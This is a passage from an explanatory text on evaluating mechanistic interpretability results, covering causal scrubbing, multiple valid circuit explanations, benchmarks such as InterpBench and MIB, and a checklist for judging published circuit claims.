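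The researchers tested the bridges on two tasks. For the first, they chose a coordinate in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark. They took the difference between its values for single and double marks, translated this difference through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations on a string that began with a double mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. For the second, they changed a coordinate that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, which had the expected but weaker effect on the dense model.

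So a readable coordinate in the sparse model can correspond to a direction that controls the dense model's output. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the two models' circuits match. Taking the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of string might have found a similar direction without a sparse model. The experiments also don't test whether the dense model computes the quotation type or passes it to the output by the same steps as the sparse circuit. A better test would use the sparse circuit to predict which changes to the dense model should change its answer and which should have no effect.

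Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. One of their proposals is to train a bridged sparse model only on text that involves an important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take far less compute than covering everything a frontier model does. The sparse model would then substitute for part of the dense one and raise the same doubts as a transcoder.

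## Checking whether a decomposition is right

Many interpretability studies, like the bridge experiments, don't test everything their readers would like to conclude from them. Anyone judging a published result has to ask what its experiments could have ruled out, whatever units the study uses.

### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that a researcher can make about a feature, each of which needs its own evidence:

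| Level | Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Representation | The activations carry some information about the feature | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activations |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder can read the feature | A decoder of that type, such as a linear probe, reaches a stated accuracy |
| 3. Identification | The learned direction is the network's own | It matches the true direction, apart from sign and scale |
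| 4. Functional substitution | A reconstruction can stand in for the activations | The model behaves the same after the replacement |
| 5. Causal deployment | The network uses the feature as claimed | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account describes the computation | It predicts the results of interventions it wasn't fitted to, both inside the network and in its output |

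Passing one level doesn't guarantee passing the others. A probe may read a feature accurately (level 2) even though the data don't determine which direction the network uses for it (level 3). A transcoder may preserve the model's output (level 4) but compute it by a different method, which fails level 6.

Level 3 is especially hard to test in a real network, because nobody has a list of the network's true features. Researchers can only look for indirect evidence, such as whether a second training run finds the same directions. For level 5, it matters how a swap changes the output. In the earlier three-unit network, the swap changed the output by activating a unit that is normally zero, so it was evidence of control but not of the mechanism.

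Suppose a paper reports a "deception feature". A probe that detects deception with 95% accuracy on new text reaches level 2. If suppressing the feature also makes the model more honest, that meets part of level 5, but the researchers still have to show that the change happened through the mechanism they describe. For level 6, they would have to predict something new, such as which later units will change or which prompts the suppression will fail on.

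### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a whole explanation at once. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of which parts of the network matter, what each one represents and which parts feed which. The researcher then replaces the activation of each part marked irrelevant with its activation on a random input. For each part labeled as representing a property, the replacement comes from a random input with the same property. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before with all these swaps made together.

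In a small example adapted from Redwood's, a network takes three dice rolls as input and determines whether the first or second is above 3. Unit A is 1 if the first roll is above 3, unit B is 1 if the second is, and the network outputs "yes" if either unit is 1.

For the rolls (5, 2, 6), the right answer is "yes". If A checks whether the first roll is above 3 and B checks whether the second is, we can replace A's activation with the one from any input whose first roll is above 3, such as (4, 1, 1). We can replace B's with the one from any input whose second roll is 3 or less, such as (1, 3, 6). A stays at 1 and B at 0, so the network still outputs "yes".

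When we test the incomplete explanation that only A matters, B's activation can come from any input. On (2, 5, 1), it will be 0 half the time, and when it is 0 the network will wrongly output "no".

| Explanation | Accuracy after scrubbing | Performance recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B both matter | 100% | 100% |
| Only A matters | 75% | 33% |
| Nothing matters | 62.5% | 0% |

In the second row, the network is always right when the first roll is above 3 and right half the time otherwise, which gives 75%. In the third, it outputs "yes" on a random 75% of inputs, and "yes" is the right answer for 75% of all inputs, so it is right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. The share recovered in the second row is therefore (75 − 62.5)/(100 − 62.5) = 33%.

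Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The explanation began with three heads. Two check that a sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Recovered performance was 88% when the explanation also covered how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it covered this for the third head instead, and 72% when it covered both. More specific explanations permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

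The standard explanation of induction heads in a two-layer model recovered only 35%. A revised explanation, which let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and added other routes for the information, recovered 86%.

A wrong explanation can still pass. Suppose that unit A responds only to 5 and 6. The network is then wrong when the first roll is 4 and the second is 3 or less, which is one input in 12. If we scrub with the explanation that A detects rolls above 3, the errors spread to 5s and 6s, but their number doesn't change. Accuracy stays at 92%, so we would find the mistake only by comparing individual outputs.

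The method also can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data. An explanation that ignores parts that suppress a behaviour, like the negative name movers, can look more complete than it is. Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability within months. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and would instead judge methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had worked fairly well on tiny models, where the explanation of modular addition held up.

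### When many explanations pass

Even a perfect score does not rule out that a different explanation would score just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

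They first ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations. They found an average of 536 readings per subnetwork, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, following the logic of distributed alignment search. They started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under swaps. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

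An invented example shows how two readings can fit the same neurons. Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons, and the output is half of their sum minus 1:

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Two different accounts of the network fit all four inputs. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", neuron 1 is on when at least one input is 1, neuron 2 is on when the inputs are not both 1, and the output is 1 when both neurons are on. If we count only activations above 2.5 as "on", neuron 1 is on when only the first input is 1, neuron 2 is on when only the second is, and the output is 1 when either neuron is on.

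Swapping activations between inputs is a stricter test. On the input (0, 1), replacing neuron 2's activation with its value from (1, 0) puts both neurons at 1 and gives an output of 0, but the first reading predicts 1 because both neurons are "on". On (1, 1), replacing neuron 2's activation with its value from (0, 0) puts both neurons at 2 and gives an output of 1, but the second reading predicts 0. Swaps therefore rule out both readings of this network, although several explanations passed this test in the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained.

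Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five made the problem worse, raising the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect matches to algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced these numbers, up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

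These counts probably overstate the problem for real models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, which many explanations can fit, and circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately. But researchers working on a language model also test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and interventions.

### Living with several explanations, or ruling them out

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. On the pragmatic view described earlier, it doesn't, because several explanations can support prediction or control. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results. Accepting several explanations is reasonable as long as people use each one only for the kinds of inputs and changes they have tested. Two explanations that agree on every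 test so far may still predict different results for an untested edit.

The alternative is to require more of an explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, and it's hard to see why one extra neuron should disqualify a completely different explanation. Méloux and colleagues look instead to causal abstraction, the formal idea behind the earlier swap tests. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea as a foundation for the field. Causal abstraction would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving out any component. The adversarial removals described earlier are one attempt at the second requirement, and no decomposition of a language model has fully passed them yet.

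It's also possible that different circuits are samples of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". The researchers chose tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times for each model and condition.

The circuits for different bands looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found for only one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

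Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits that worked equally well. The researchers suggest extracting the circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. They also found that keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected unit, rather than only the selected connections, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They didn't look for differences between features inside a unit, so the mechanisms could still differ at that level.

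### Networks with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing methods on networks whose mechanisms they already know. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns a program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench, from 2024, provides partly synthetic models with specified circuits.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on InterpBench, a benchmark of models with known circuits, where higher is better. Random connections scored 0.44 and plain EAP scored 0.73. One version of EAP-IG did best, with 0.81, but the version that generally does best on real language models scored only 0.71. A method's ranking on models with known circuits may therefore be a poor guide to its ranking on real language models, and vice versa.

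*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses the known circuits to test the scores instead of the search methods. It takes two circuits of the same size, one better than the other, and checks whether a score can rank the worse one higher. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned three requirements into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. The requirements are that a circuit preserves the behaviour, that the behaviour is localised in it, and that it contains nothing superfluous. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites the 2024 paper as part of the evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary.

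### What the MIB leaderboard measures

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, mostly uses ordinary language models, whose true circuits are unknown, so its circuit track scores circuits by their faithfulness instead. The track has two summary scores. CMD, used in the earlier comparison of methods on the name task, is the average distance between faithfulness and 1. CPR is the average faithfulness, and higher is better.

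CPR and CMD can give conflicting results. A series of circuits with a faithfulness of 0 at half the sizes and 2 at the other half has a CPR of 1, the same as a perfect copy of the model. But its CMD is also 1, while a perfect copy has a CMD of 0.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest CPR so far. Its method learns to rank the model's parts by training on circuits of many sizes at once. As of September 2026, it led the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But a CPR of 5.6 means the circuits favored the right answer several times as strongly as the intact models did.

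Arora and colleagues point out this flaw in CPR. They also note that even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because CPR weights large circuits heavily. Their alternative measures how often a circuit still rates the right answer above the wrong one, and it gives small circuits more weight.

Other methods do better on CMD, where lower scores are better. On the five tasks for Llama 3.1 8B, Arad and colleagues list scores of 0.00 to 0.22 for the usual version of EAP-IG, against about 0.74 for random connections. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that relevance patching was best on three of these tasks and second on the other two. For circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduced JuntaLearner, which had an average CMD of about 0.24 across 12 combinations of model and task, compared with about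 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution. CMD is the better guide for explaining the model, since an explanation should reproduce the model's weaknesses too.

MIB's second track tests whether researchers can find a named variable in the activations. One task asks about cities, and the researcher tries to change what the model answers about one attribute by swapping the right part of an activation. Here are the percentages of swaps that worked as predicted in Llama 3.1, averaged over layers:

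| What the researcher swaps | Continent | Country | Language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Selected SAE latents | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Selected neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| The same, trained with a simple nonlinear function | 84 | 70 | 72 |
| The same, trained with an extra MLP | 83 | 70 | 72 |

SAE latents did no better than neurons, as Mueller and colleagues had already found. The methods in the last two rows come from a team in the 2025 competition. They use nonlinear maps, so they need the random-network control described earlier. On a variable for carrying the one in addition, the simpler nonlinear version scored 53 and distributed alignment search scored 54, so the gain doesn't hold for every variable.

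An average over all prompts can also hide whether a circuit explains the model's errors or only its correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Llama 3.1 gets 122 of the 586 public test questions wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores circuits separately on the model's correct answers and its errors.

### Damage to other tasks

Li and Subramani's specificity gap compared how much removing different circuits damages the same task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead remove one circuit and compare the damage across tasks. Their score is the damage to the circuit's own task minus the average damage to the other tasks. For example, if removing a circuit destroys 90% of the performance on its own task and 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% on four others, its score is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60.

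Counting damage to other tasks changes which methods look good. In Qwen3-1.7B, on four of five tasks, removing the circuit found by one version of EAP-IG hurt the circuit's own task as much as removing those found by the strongest methods. But on three of the five, the net score was negative, meaning that removal hurt the other tasks more than the circuit's own task.

JuntaLearner scored higher on this measure than the gradient-based methods and Matryoshka attribution, averaging 0.48 against Matryoshka's 0.36. This is partly because JuntaLearner trains on the effect of removing a circuit, while Matryoshka trains on the effect of keeping it. A simple baseline, which patches each head separately and ranks the heads by the size and sign of their effects, did almost as well at 0.47 but was slower. On Llama 3.1 8B, patching every head took 97 minutes, while JuntaLearner's slowest task took 14–16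 minutes.

No single number covers all of this. *CircuitKIT* reports its measures separately because a circuit that recovers the behaviour may still overlap little with a known circuit or have little practical use. Barez and colleagues also want standardised evaluation, and propose judging a claim on five dimensions, with a protocol that combines them.

### A checklist for a published result

1. Compare the result with a baseline. This could be a random circuit of the same size, a dictionary that stays close to its random starting values, or the same search on an untrained network. Include the simplest rival method too.
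2. Test it on held-out inputs, including kinds that the researchers didn't use to find the units. The pruned pronoun circuits looked right until somebody tried two names of the same gender.
3. Measure side effects on other tasks, including some that seem unrelated.
4. Look for a prediction that the researchers made before running the experiment and that could have failed. The bracket circuit's prediction that the full model would fail on long nested lists is a good example.
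5. Repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds and different samples of the data. If the units change, check whether they still do the same job before calling any of them the network's own.
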